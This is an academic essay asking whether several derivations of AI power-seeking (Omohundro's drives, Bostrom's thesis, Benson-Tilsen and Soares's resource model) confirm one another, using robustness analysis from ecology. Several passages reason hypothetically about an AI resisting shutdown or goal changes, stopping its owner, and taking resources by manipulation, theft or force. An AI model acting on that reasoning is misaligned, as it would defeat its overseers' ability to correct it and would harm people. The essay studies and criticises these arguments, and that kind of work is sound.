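# Robustness analysis of instrumental convergence: do several derivations of power-seeking confirm one another?

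## The instrumental convergence thesis and the method of robustness analysis

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. An artificial agent whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi and another whose only aim is to make paperclips could both benefit from electricity, computing hardware and continuing to run. Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known statement of the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, and much of the later concern about advanced AI relies on this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, traces that reliance in an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who holds that some AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will seek power over people, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. The usual reason for expecting such systems to seek power is that power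 is useful for almost any goal.

Writers have reached conclusions of this kind in quite different ways. Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally from what a rational agent would have reason to do. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask what an agent with randomly drawn desires would choose. Empowerment, a more loosely related measure from information theory, gives the amount of control that an agent's actions have over what it later observes.

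It is unclear whether this agreement should raise confidence in the thesis. Several arguments support a conclusion better than one does if they could have failed separately, and there is some reason to doubt that these could have. According to Thorstad, most of the theorems build on the single model that Turner and colleagues introduced, with a 2015 result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as the exception. The conclusions also match only partly. Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave more choices open later, but none toward survival or acquiring resources.

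Ecologists and economists often have several unrealistic models of the same thing that agree on some result. Philosophers of science have described a method for such cases, called robustness analysis, which compares models with different idealizations to find which results they share and what those results depend on. An idealization is an assumption that the modeller knows to be false of the real system but makes to keep the model simple or solvable. We can compare derivations of a result only if the result is definite, but the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims.

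### What would help a goal, and what an agent will do

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants for what it leads to. Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, puts almost no limit on final goals. A very capable agent might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. This seems to make such agents unpredictable, but Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to recover some predictability. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals may still be able to work out its instrumental goals. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which nobody has a drive to fill in, but which people with many different aims file because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most of those aims.

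Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many final goals and situations, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Power is not a separate item on his list, but Gallow names Carlsmith and Turner et al. among those who have since proposed it.

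The argument depends on the step from the values being helpful to agents pursuing them. Thorstad separates the two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many goals and many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Gallow draws nearly the same distinction and rejects the inference from the first claim to the second. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue all sorts of ends, but it does not follow that Gallow is at all likely to try to become one, since the attempt would take time worth more than the money and would probably fail.

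Two terms from decision theory make the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit exact. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act. A rational agent, in the decision-theoretic sense, chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose that success at a task has utility 10 and failure 0, and that the agent's chance of success is 0.5 but would be 0.8 if it had more money. Having the money would raise its expected utility from 5 to 8, so Goal Realization is true of this agent. But suppose that getting the money also requires sacrifices that reduce its utility by 4. Pursuing the money then has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 from attempting the task without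 it, so Goal Pursuit is false of the same agent with the same goal.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that the gap closes for a superintelligent agent, which could acquire money, technology and other resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so a claim about low costs is already a claim about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. This seems right about some costs and less so about others. Time and energy are costs for almost any goal with a deadline or a need for fuel, and a more capable agent would presumably use less of both. But an agent may also have to give up things it values for their own sake, and being more capable need not reduce that loss.

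Thorstad argues that agents have several goals at once, and that the usefulness of money for most of them does not settle how far an agent would sacrifice its other goals to get it. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support Carlsmith's conclusion, since it leaves open how much power agents would pursue. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks, and very few try to take over the world. He gives the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

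Gallow's version of the second claim is about what it would be instrumentally rational for an agent to pursue, while Thorstad's is about what agents are likely to pursue. The first supports the second only if the agents are reliably rational. A derivation from decision theory can therefore establish at most Gallow's version. Predicting behaviour from it requires the further assumption that the agent is well described as maximizing expected utility, and Thorstad notes, without pursuing the point, that this may not be obvious of artificial agents.

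Two derivations of power-seeking may reach different conclusions, because "power" can mean different things. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is always worth having, but Gallow points out that this is true by definition and has no more consequences than the fact that free birthday candles are worth having. If power means having more options, the claim that it is always worth having is substantive and could be false, since more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them.

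### Models that are all false

Each derivation starts from assumptions that nobody believes are true of a real machine. Gallow, for example, assumes that an agent is ideally rational and that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, while granting that it is fair to wonder whether a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task. A result from such a model could reflect something about agents in general or come from the idealizations, and the model alone does not show which.

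The biologist Richard Levins described the same difficulty in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful model of a few interacting and evolving species might need a hundred simultaneous differential equations, with more parameters than anyone could measure and a solution that nobody could interpret. So biologists simplify, and then have to ask whether a conclusion depends on the essentials of the model or on the simplifications. With a road map this is easy, because everyone knows that the distances on it represent something and the colours do not, and that a microscope would reveal only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model it is often hard to tell which features represent the world and which belong only to the model.

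Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models still lead to similar results, the result is what he called a robust theorem, relatively free of the details of any one model. He wrote, "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are the simplifications, which need to be independent. The models share the biological assumption on purpose, so a shared assumption does not by itself mean that a set of models fails the test. Whether it fails depends largely on whether the shared assumption is a fact about the system being modeled or another simplification.

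Levins's own example shows how a modeller chooses which model to build next. The proposition is that species in an uncertain environment will evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions. In one model, the environment comes in a few distinct kinds, and the curve describing how fitness falls away from an organism's best conditions has the same shape for every type of organism. Another model allows a continuum of environments and lets the curve take any shape as long as the area under it stays the same. Both models give broad niches under uncertainty. But Levins noticed that they share a simplification, since both find the optimal population and ignore genetics. To remove it, he built a third model with one gene in two variants, where the rules of inheritance restrict which populations can occur.

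Levins also gave an example of agreement that is weak evidence. The standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, describes a population of size x with growth rate r in an environment that can support K individuals. One can derive from it that a higher growth rate leads to a smaller average population, and the biologist Egbert Leigh got the same result from a system of many predators and prey without K. Levins explained both results by the fact that a high r in either model speeds up the population's crash from above its sustainable level as well as its growth from below. Nobody intended this when they defined r, and it may or may not be true of real animals. The result can also reverse if the equation includes a constant rate of loss to outside predators, a term −px. With K fixed at 100 and p at 0.2, the population settles at 80 when r is 1 and at 90 when r is 2.

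The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea well beyond models. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) applies the term "robustness analysis" to anything that follows four procedures: to analyse a variety of independent derivations, identifications or measurements; to look for what stays the same across them; to determine how far the sameness extends and what conditions it depends on; and to explain any relevant case where it fails. This includes seeing and touching the same table, and measuring one psychological trait with different tests.

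Wimsatt argues that several routes to a conclusion should support it better than one. A chain of reasoning gets weaker with every step. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and the steps fail independently, then all ten steps of a ten-step chain are sound only about 60 per cent of the time. But a conclusion with several routes to it loses its support only if every route fails. Three independent chains, each with a 40 per cent chance of failure, all fail together about 6 per cent of the time. This gain depends on the chains failing independently, and Wimsatt warns of an "illusory robustness" that arises when people presume an independence that is not there.

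Most later writers discuss the version of the method in Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005). It has four steps, some of which can run at the same time. First, the theorist examines a group of similar but distinct models to see whether they share a result. Second, the theorist looks for the common structure, the assumptions that produce the shared result in every model that yields it. Third, the theorist interprets the mathematics as a description of something in the world and can then state a conditional: other things equal, if a system has the common structure, it will also show the shared result. Weisberg adopts the existing name "robust theorem" for this conditional. Fourth, the theorist varies the situation to find out what breaks the connection, ideally replacing the vague "other things equal" with a list of specific conditions.

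A robust theorem is weaker than the result the models share. It is the conditional claim that the result will hold where the common structure is present and nothing interferes. That a real system meets these two conditions must be shown separately. It is disputed whether the models' agreement is itself evidence; Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that it is not.

### The Volterra principle

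The standard example of the method is about fish. During the First World War there was much less fishing in the Adriatic, and fishery statistics showed that the balance between predators and prey had shifted in favour of the predators. When fishing returned to its earlier level, the balance shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain this, as *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) recounts, and did so with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had found independently. With V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators, in Weisberg's notation, they are:

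dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

The prey multiply at rate r when there are no predators. Predators catch prey at a rate that depends on a and on the size of both populations, and they turn caught prey into new predators at rate b. Without prey, the predators die off at rate m.

Neither population changes when both equations equal zero. The predator equation then gives abV = m, so the equilibrium number of prey is V* = m/(ab). The prey equation gives r = aP, so the equilibrium number of predators is P* = r/a. In this model the populations cycle endlessly around the equilibrium instead of settling there, but their averages over time equal it. Contrary to what one might guess, the prey's growth rate helps determine the equilibrium number of predators, not of prey, and the predators' death rate helps determine the equilibrium number of prey.

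If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the equilibrium is V* = 0.5/0.05 = 10 prey and P* = 1/0.1 = 10 predators. Suppose a pesticide harms both species, lowering r by 0.2 to 0.8 and raising m by 0.2 to 0.7. The new equilibrium has more prey, V* = 0.7/0.05 = 14, and fewer predators, P* = 0.8/0.1 = 8. The ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, so anything that lowers r and raises m reduces it. This is the Volterra principle. Fishing has the same effect as the pesticide, so less fishing during the war meant relatively more predators.

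The model describes real animals poorly. Only predators limit the number of prey, predators never get full, and the size of the cycles depends only on the starting populations. Weisberg therefore examines which results still hold when the model changes. One variant adds density dependence, a ceiling K on the number of prey the environment can support, by multiplying the prey's growth term by (1 − V/K). This removes the endless cycles. A further variant keeps the ceiling and adds satiation, so that each predator can catch at most c prey per unit of time. The catch per predator changes from aV to c(1 − e^(−aV/c)), which levels off as prey become plentiful. With K = 100, c = 5 and the other numbers as before, the equilibria are as follows.

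| Model | Prey and predators before the pesticide | Prey and predators after it |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 10 and 10 | 14 and 8 |
| With a ceiling on prey | 10 and 9 | 14 and 6.9 |
| With the ceiling and satiation | 11.2 and 9.9 | 16.4 and 7.8 |

The numbers vary from row to row, but the direction of change stays the same. The cycles, however, were an artefact of the original equations.

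Weisberg, following the ecologist Joan Roughgarden, attributes this result to a structure the models share, in which the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the abundance of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the abundance of prey. Combining this structure with the result gives the robust theorem that, other things equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and decrease the predators where the two populations control each other in this way. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, later restated the condition as negative coupling, which means that more predators make for fewer prey and more prey make for more predators. An ecologist could check this condition in a lake without writing down any equation.

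*The Volterra Principle Generalized* takes the search for limits further with a proof that covers a whole class of models. The prey's growth per head may be any function f(V) that does not rise as prey become more numerous, and the catch per predator may be any function p(V) that does rise. For simplicity, the model counts each unit of catch as a unit of new predators. At equilibrium, p(V) equals m and the ratio of predators to prey is rf(V)/m. The pesticide raises m, so p(V) and therefore V must rise, which means f(V) cannot rise. Since the pesticide also lowers r, the ratio must fall. Nothing else about the shape of the two functions matters. The paper concludes that the seemingly independent models are cases of one general model, and that confidence in the result comes from seeing that it does not depend on their particular idealizations.

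The proof also shows that the exact wording of a shared result can matter a great deal, since it covers the ratio of predators to prey and not their absolute numbers. Suppose f is constant, so that there is no ceiling on prey, and p(V) = V/(1 + V), so that predators get full. With r = 1 and m = 0.5, the equilibrium is 1 unit of prey and 2 of predators. If r falls to 0.9 and m rises to 0.6, the equilibrium becomes 1.5 units of prey and 2.25 of predators. The ratio of predators to prey has fallen, as the theorem requires, but there are more predators than before. (The equilibrium in this example is unstable, so real populations that followed these equations would not stay near it.) Predators become fewer relative to prey in every model of the class, but concluding that their absolute number falls requires further assumptions.

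### Three ways to vary a model

Weisberg and Reisman distinguish three kinds of robustness and claim that the Volterra principle has all of them. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the numbers in the model change. The principle easily meets this condition, because the pesticide lowers rb/m whatever positive values r, a, b and m start from. A result has structural robustness if it still holds when the model's assumptions about the system change, for example when one adds a ceiling on prey numbers or a limit on how much predators eat. It has representational robustness if it still holds when the modeller describes the system in a different mathematical framework.

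To test for representational robustness, they replaced the differential equations with two individual-based models. The equations treat each population as a single quantity that varies smoothly. An individual-based model has a finite number of separate animals in a space made up of discrete places, and time moves in steps. Chance helped decide what happened at each step in these two models, so they have no equilibrium formula to solve, and finding out what a pesticide does requires simulations. They report that the Volterra principle holds there too. The result therefore does not come from treating populations as continuous quantities, a simplification that every version with differential equations had shared.

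A change of framework is the largest of these changes. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, observe that models built with different techniques have a stronger intuitive claim to be independent. They add that successful replications across frameworks are hard to find, and that failures may be more useful. Their example comes from network epistemology, which models how communities of scientists share information. Kevin Zollman had obtained results with agents that learn by Bayesian updating, and models in another framework had reproduced them. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues then modeled scientists as exchanging arguments, did not reproduce the results, and traced the difference to particular assumptions that the earlier models lacked. This narrowed the kind of inquiry to which the original results apply.

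More than one of these labels applies to the derivations of power-seeking. Theorems that build on Turner and colleagues' model usually keep its framework and change an assumption, such as how the agent chooses. If the conclusion still holds, it is structurally robust, though the later theorems still depend on the framework's own assumptions. Other derivations use different formalisms. One uses states and rewards, another possible worlds and desires, and a third bits of information. Comparing across these formalisms tests representational robustness, and it is the comparison from which we would hope to learn most.

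Robustness analysis is harder to carry out here than it was for predators and prey. When models share a mathematical framework, their common structure can be the same piece of mathematics, and a theorist can isolate it and prove that it yields the result. Weisberg concedes that across frameworks, theorists may have to rely on judgement and experience to decide that two structures are relevantly similar. Houkes and Vaesen add in *Robust!* that modellers choose in advance which family of models to examine when they vary parameters or structure, but that there seems to be no such family when they vary the framework. It is therefore unclear what would count as examining enough models.

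The label "robustness analysis" may not fit the derivations of instrumental convergence. Houkes and colleagues describe robustness analysis as a procedure that starts from one model, varies it and checks what is conserved. Looking for features that models of fusion plasmas and models of residential segregation happen to share would not qualify. Weisberg and Reisman deliberately used simulated animals to re-describe the system that the differential equations already described, with the same two species and the same intervention. Nobody designed the decision-theoretic results, the theorems about Markov decision processes and the measure of empowerment as re-descriptions of a single system. They also have no quantity in common, whereas the models of predation shared the numbers of predators and prey. Someone who wants to treat them as a case of representational robustness first has to show that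 "more choices later", "more reward on average" and "more bits of control" measure the same thing.

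## The argument from rational goal pursuit: Omohundro, Bostrom and the resource model

The earliest derivation is a verbal argument about what an agent with a goal would have reason to do. It uses no measure of choices, reward or control. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system. His usual example is a chess robot that cares only about winning games of chess.

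Expected-utility maximization alone does not imply any drives, because an agent that assigns the same utility to every outcome maximizes expected utility whatever it does and has no drives. Each drive needs at least one further premise about the goal or the environment, and some need many more than others.

### The drives

The drive toward self-improvement depends on whether the benefits outweigh the effort. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a more efficient algorithm takes effort only once but benefits the system for the rest of its life. Suppose that an improvement takes three days of work and makes the system 10 per cent faster. In 100 days the system would then get through 1.1 × 97 = 106.7 days' worth of its old work, so it should make the improvement. In 20 days it would get through only 1.1 × 17 = 18.7 days' worth, so it should not. The drive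 therefore needs a long enough horizon and an improvement that takes little enough effort, and rationality does not guarantee either. Where the drive does exist, Omohundro expects it to be hard to block. A system without access to its own machine code would treat that barrier as a problem to work around. Even a system designed to feel revulsion at changing itself could build other agents to run the improved computations, or add a layer of software on top of its basic code and modify that layer. Because a careless modification could permanently change its goals, a system would also try to understand its own design and make its goals explicit before modifying itself.

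The drive to preserve one's utility function comes closer to following from expected-utility maximization alone. An agent judges a proposed change to its utility function by its current one. If someone wants to make the chess robot care about checkers too, the robot predicts that it would play less chess, so it resists. The main further premise is that the agent's later behaviour depends on its later utility function.

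But this reasoning gives the agent grounds to refuse only changes that are bad by its present standards, and some changes are good by those standards. Omohundro mentions three such cases. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, for example one that rewards time when its stored utility function has the value zero. The utility function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it, a case he credits to Carl Shulman.

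He regards these as odd cases, but Omohundro later adds more ordinary ones, such as a defeated military system that accepts new goals to avoid destruction. Suppose the chess robot has a 0.2 chance of escaping shutdown and winning 100 more games. Its owner offers to keep it running if it accepts a goal that includes checkers. With that goal, it would win 50 games of chess. Refusing gives it 20 expected chess wins and accepting gives it 50, so the robot should accept the new goal.

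The case for self-protection depends on more facts about the world. The robot wins no games once someone has unplugged it, so it has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro also argues that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying, it will have a reason to stop him permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. This assumes that the robot can stop him and that trying would not lose it more games than it saves. The robot's survival must also make a difference to its goal. It does if the goal is for this particular robot to win, but a machine that wants there to be many paperclips need not survive if another machine would make them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which two AIs have the same goal and the less capable one does best to destroy itself and leave everything to the other. Omohundro thinks that copies of a system would usually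 still protect themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

The argument for acquiring resources assumes that most goals require matter, energy and computation, and that more of these usually leads to better outcomes. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for books and tutors. Omohundro adds that a system would rather have resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. It would get them from other agents by trade, manipulation, theft or force, whichever is best given what those agents can do in response. The drive arises only if the goal keeps benefiting from more resources and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of getting them. A robot that wanted to win a single game by Friday would soon have all the computing power it could use, and the LessWrong Wiki mentions a possible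 goal of using as few resources as possible.

Omohundro lists efficiency as a separate drive, and one part of it depends on hardly any facts about the environment. A system should divide its resources so that an extra unit would add the same expected utility wherever it went. If a unit of memory adds 5 to expected utility in the robot's chess search but only 2 in its vision, moving one unit from vision to search gains 3. This reasoning holds for any goal that both parts serve, but it only covers resources the agent already has and gives the agent no reason to take anyone else's.

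Bostrom kept most of this list but changed the claim. Omohundro had predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge, through learning and self-improvement, on one architecture with these drives. Bostrom's thesis is about what would help with many goals in many situations, and it does not depend on a common architecture, so the AI that should destroy itself is an exception that does not refute it. He also listed better technology separately and included the drive to become rational under cognitive enhancement. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many items on both lists can count as forms of power, since survival, resources, information and better reasoning can all increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals.

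### Why expect an agent to maximize expected utility?

Most of this reasoning is about agents that already maximize expected utility. The drive toward rationality is supposed to explain why capable systems would become such agents. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem from economics to show that any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or else be open to exploitation, in the sense of losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

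His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she has $300 and a ticket for a weekend in Chicago, and will pay $10 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. A dealer gives her the New York ticket, then the Memphis ticket, then the Chicago ticket, charging $10 for each exchange. She now has the ticket she started with and $270. After ten rounds she has the same ticket and no money. Economists call this a money pump.

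It matters that all the tickets are for the same weekend, because preferences for being in certain places at certain times need not be circular. An Alignment Forum post, *consistencies as meta preferences*, answers Omohundro with the example of someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person pays to travel in circles and has no reason to stop. So an agent that keeps paying to return to where it started is not necessarily irrational.

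Omohundro argues that competition between firms or species only removes weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. This argument is somewhat circular, because a system that treats the loss of $30 as a reason to rewrite itself must already care about its resources and have a fairly settled view of which futures are better. An agent with circular preferences may not have such a view.

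Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximization in his own work but calls it a substantive assumption. He doubts the argument from sure losses and cites critical appraisals by Elliot Thornley and by Adam Bales, who wrote *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. One difficulty is that a money pump like the one above rules out only circular preferences, while an expected-utility maximizer also has complete preferences: for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

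Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. She still has no preference if the teaching job pays $100 more, although she would rather teach with the extra $100 than without it. No utility function can represent these preferences. If the two original jobs had equal utility, the extra $100 would make teaching better than nursing, and if they had unequal utility, she would have preferred one of them from the start.

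She could lose $100 through two exchanges that her preferences allow but do not require. She could exchange the better-paid teaching job for the nursing job, since she does not prefer either, and then exchange the nursing job for the teaching job without the extra $100. She can avoid this loss and keep her incomplete preferences by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she would accept the nursing job and refuse the second exchange.

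In Tarsney's framework, an expected-utility maximizer ranks future possibilities in a fixed order, regardless of its past choices. The woman in this example does not, because whether she may take the ordinary teaching job depends on what she gave up earlier. So she avoids exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximizer.

This matters for the self-preservation drive because an agent might have no preference between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow, even if one option were made slightly worse. It would then have no preference for giving up something small to gain another day. Such an agent may be hard to build, but the argument from exploitation does not show that capable agents must be different.

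### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument about resources in mathematical form. Its model divides the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can consume resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter, a technology or anything else that makes further actions possible. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and chooses a feasible strategy with the highest total.

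The agent can leave resources unused, so it can do anything with a larger stock that it could do with a smaller one. This is a case of option inclusion, which means that everything achievable after one choice is also achievable after the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that extra resources are never harmful, and that they have positive value if the best available strategy needs them.

The main theorem starts with a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. Let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose that there is a way of acting in the region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". Suppose also that there is a plan b for the other regions that satisfies three conditions:

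- The cheap lunch does not need any resources that plan b is using elsewhere.
- The new resources are enough to carry out plan b.
- Plan b gives more utility than u.

Every optimal strategy then includes an action that produces new resources in the region. A further theorem covers agents that do care about the region. If Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region, the same conclusion holds when

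U(b) > u + Δ.

The proof is short. A strategy that takes nothing from the region gets at most u elsewhere plus the value of the region's best state. A strategy that uses the cheap lunch and plan b gets more than u + Δ elsewhere plus at least the value of the region's worst state, which is Δ below the best, so its total is higher.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region consists of bits with the value 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible and may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

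Suppose there are only two regions, with two bits each. People live in region h, which starts as 1, 1. Region g starts as 0, 0, and the agent values each 1 there at 1. If it takes nothing from h, it can burn one bit in g and use the energy to set the other to 1, so u is 1. If it burns both bits in h, it can set both bits in g to 1 and get 2. An agent indifferent to h will therefore burn everything in it. If the agent values each 1 in h at w, leaving h alone gives it 1 + 2w, so it burns h when w is less than 0.5 and leaves it alone when w is more than 0.5. The theorem's condition has the same cutoff, since Δ is 2w.

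With m bits in each region and at least m zeros outside h, an agent indifferent to h burns all the bits in h or all but one. An agent that cares about h still burns the zeros there or changes them to 1s, with at most one exception, even if the inhabitants wanted some zeros. The general theorem has a much weaker conclusion, because one action that yields one unit of energy would satisfy it. The agent takes nearly everything in the Bit Universe because every bit contains energy, extracting it requires none, and there is nearly always a use for it.

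Applying the result to Earth requires the further claim that an agent would gain more resources by taking Earth's than it would use up in doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates of about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, and another 100 million joules per square metre stored in biomass. They argue that larger supplies in space would not protect us, since the agent could take those and Earth's as well, and that the benefits of trade would not protect us once the agent could get more by force. The argument about space seems right for an agent that can work in both places at once. The agent in their model always can, because it acts in every region at every step and is limited only by its resources.

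Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could literally maximize expected utility in a realistic environment. Their agent also stands outside the regions it acts on, which makes survival awkward to model. One could represent death by adding a region whose state can take away all the agent's useful actions, but they call such solutions somewhat ad hoc. The theorems therefore support the drive to acquire resources but give little support to the other drives.

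### Thorstad's objections to the model

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat us badly, but finds this unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. But the argument for catastrophic risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people to some extent.

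For those agents, the model describes trade-offs. Thorstad thinks it unremarkable that an agent would sometimes move resources out of the human region because they can do more good elsewhere, since most decision-makers sometimes should. A further argument is needed to show that the agent would find, and prefer, an option that takes enough resources to disempower humanity permanently. Philosophers have many ways of resisting such trade-offs, including moral constraints on maximizing value, extra weight for whoever is worst off, and limits on how much utility anything can have. An agent clever enough to overpower humanity could presumably understand these, but in the Bit Universe its utility is just a weighted count of 1s.

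This is a strong reason not to base predictions on the Bit Universe. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument as a whole, because the orthogonality thesis allows an agent to fully understand a moral constraint and not care about it. Thorstad replies that this lack of motivation also needs an argument.

The weight on region h comes from outside the model, and Thorstad suggests that human designers could make it large. The agent would then move resources into h. In the two-region example, a large w protects both 1s. That weight would not help people who wanted one of the bits to be 0, so the designers would also have to get the content of the utility function right. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are too complicated for an agent's goals to match them by chance. That may be true, but their theorems do not support it.

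Thorstad also proposes some simple fixes. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by γ or γ², or ignore any act with a low γ. Suppose that stripping a region has a utility of 10,000 and a γ of 0.01, while a harmless alternative has a utility of 50 and a γ of 1. Multiplying by γ gives 100 against 50, so the agent still strips the region. Multiplying by γ² gives 1 against 50, so it chooses the alternative. A minimum γ of 0.5 would also rule out the stripping, and would do so however much the agent stood to gain. All three fixes depend on the agent estimating γ accurately.

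### What it means to promote a goal

Philosophers had used convergent reasons before Bostrom. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of John Rawls, whose theory of justice relies on "primary goods" that people would want whatever else they wanted. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. The conclusion is that almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

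Sharadin accepts the first premise and thinks the conclusion follows, but he argues that the second premise needs an account of what "promotes" means. On probabilistic accounts, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, while fit-based accounts appeal to how the act fits with the goal. He argues that neither kind of account supports the premise, and that accepting either undermines the case for the worrying conclusion.

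The probabilistic account needs more detail, because an act makes an outcome more likely only in comparison with something else. Suppose an agent wants to calculate a certain digit of pi by the end of the year. It has a 0.6 chance of success if it does nothing new, 0.9 if it rents more computers, and 0.7 if it tries to seize the world's power stations. Trying to seize the power stations promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but hinders it compared with renting computers.

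The best reply is probably to drop promotion and compare the agent's options directly. Tarsney counts something as a convergent instrumental goal if it would be rational to pursue it given most final goals, and he understands rationality as maximizing expected utility. This needs no baseline, since the agent picks the best of the three options and rents the computers. But the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit remains, so the defender still has to show that extreme acquisition is often the best option. The reply also depends on expected-utility maximization, unlike the argument about reasons.

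### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object specifically to the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. An agent fails at this if it has a goal and does not take a means that the goal requires. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it does not fail in this way. If the chess robot gives up chess for checkers, it is not then neglecting the means to any goal it has.

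A defender can answer that the robot might have to do something to bring the change about. Suppose it must press a button to accept the new goal, and it expects to win 100 more games of chess if it refuses and 10 if it presses the button. It still wants to win at chess when it chooses, so pressing the button is the worse option by that standard. Failing to protect its utility function is also worse by that standard when protection would take little effort.

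The answer assumes that rationality requires an agent to care now about results that it will not care about when they arrive. Expected-utility maximization does require this, because the agent evaluates the whole future with the utility function it has when it chooses. The timing problem therefore seems more serious for the claim that means-rationality in general requires agents to keep their goals than for Omohundro's version of the argument. (Gallow also derives a tendency to preserve desires, from different premises.) Even Omohundro's version only covers changes that the agent can foresee and prevent. A rational agent's goal can still change in ways that it cannot foresee or cannot prevent, so rationality does not guarantee that the goal will last.

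### The assumptions of this derivation

The informal argument uses the following assumptions, though not every drive needs all of them:

- The agent maximizes expected utility, which requires complete preferences.
- It evaluates the future, including any change to its goals, by the utility function it has now.
- It can foresee how its actions, or other people's interference, will affect its goal.
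- Its goal continues to benefit from more resources or ability, over a period long enough to repay the cost of getting them.
- Its goal would do worse if it stopped operating or if its utility function changed.
- It has ways of improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring resources that cost less than they gain, counting everything else it values.

The resource model keeps expected-utility maximization and adds several assumptions of its own:

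- The world consists of separate regions that affect one another only through the agent's resources.
- The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.
- Unused resources do no harm.
- The agent stands outside the world it acts on and can act in every region at once.
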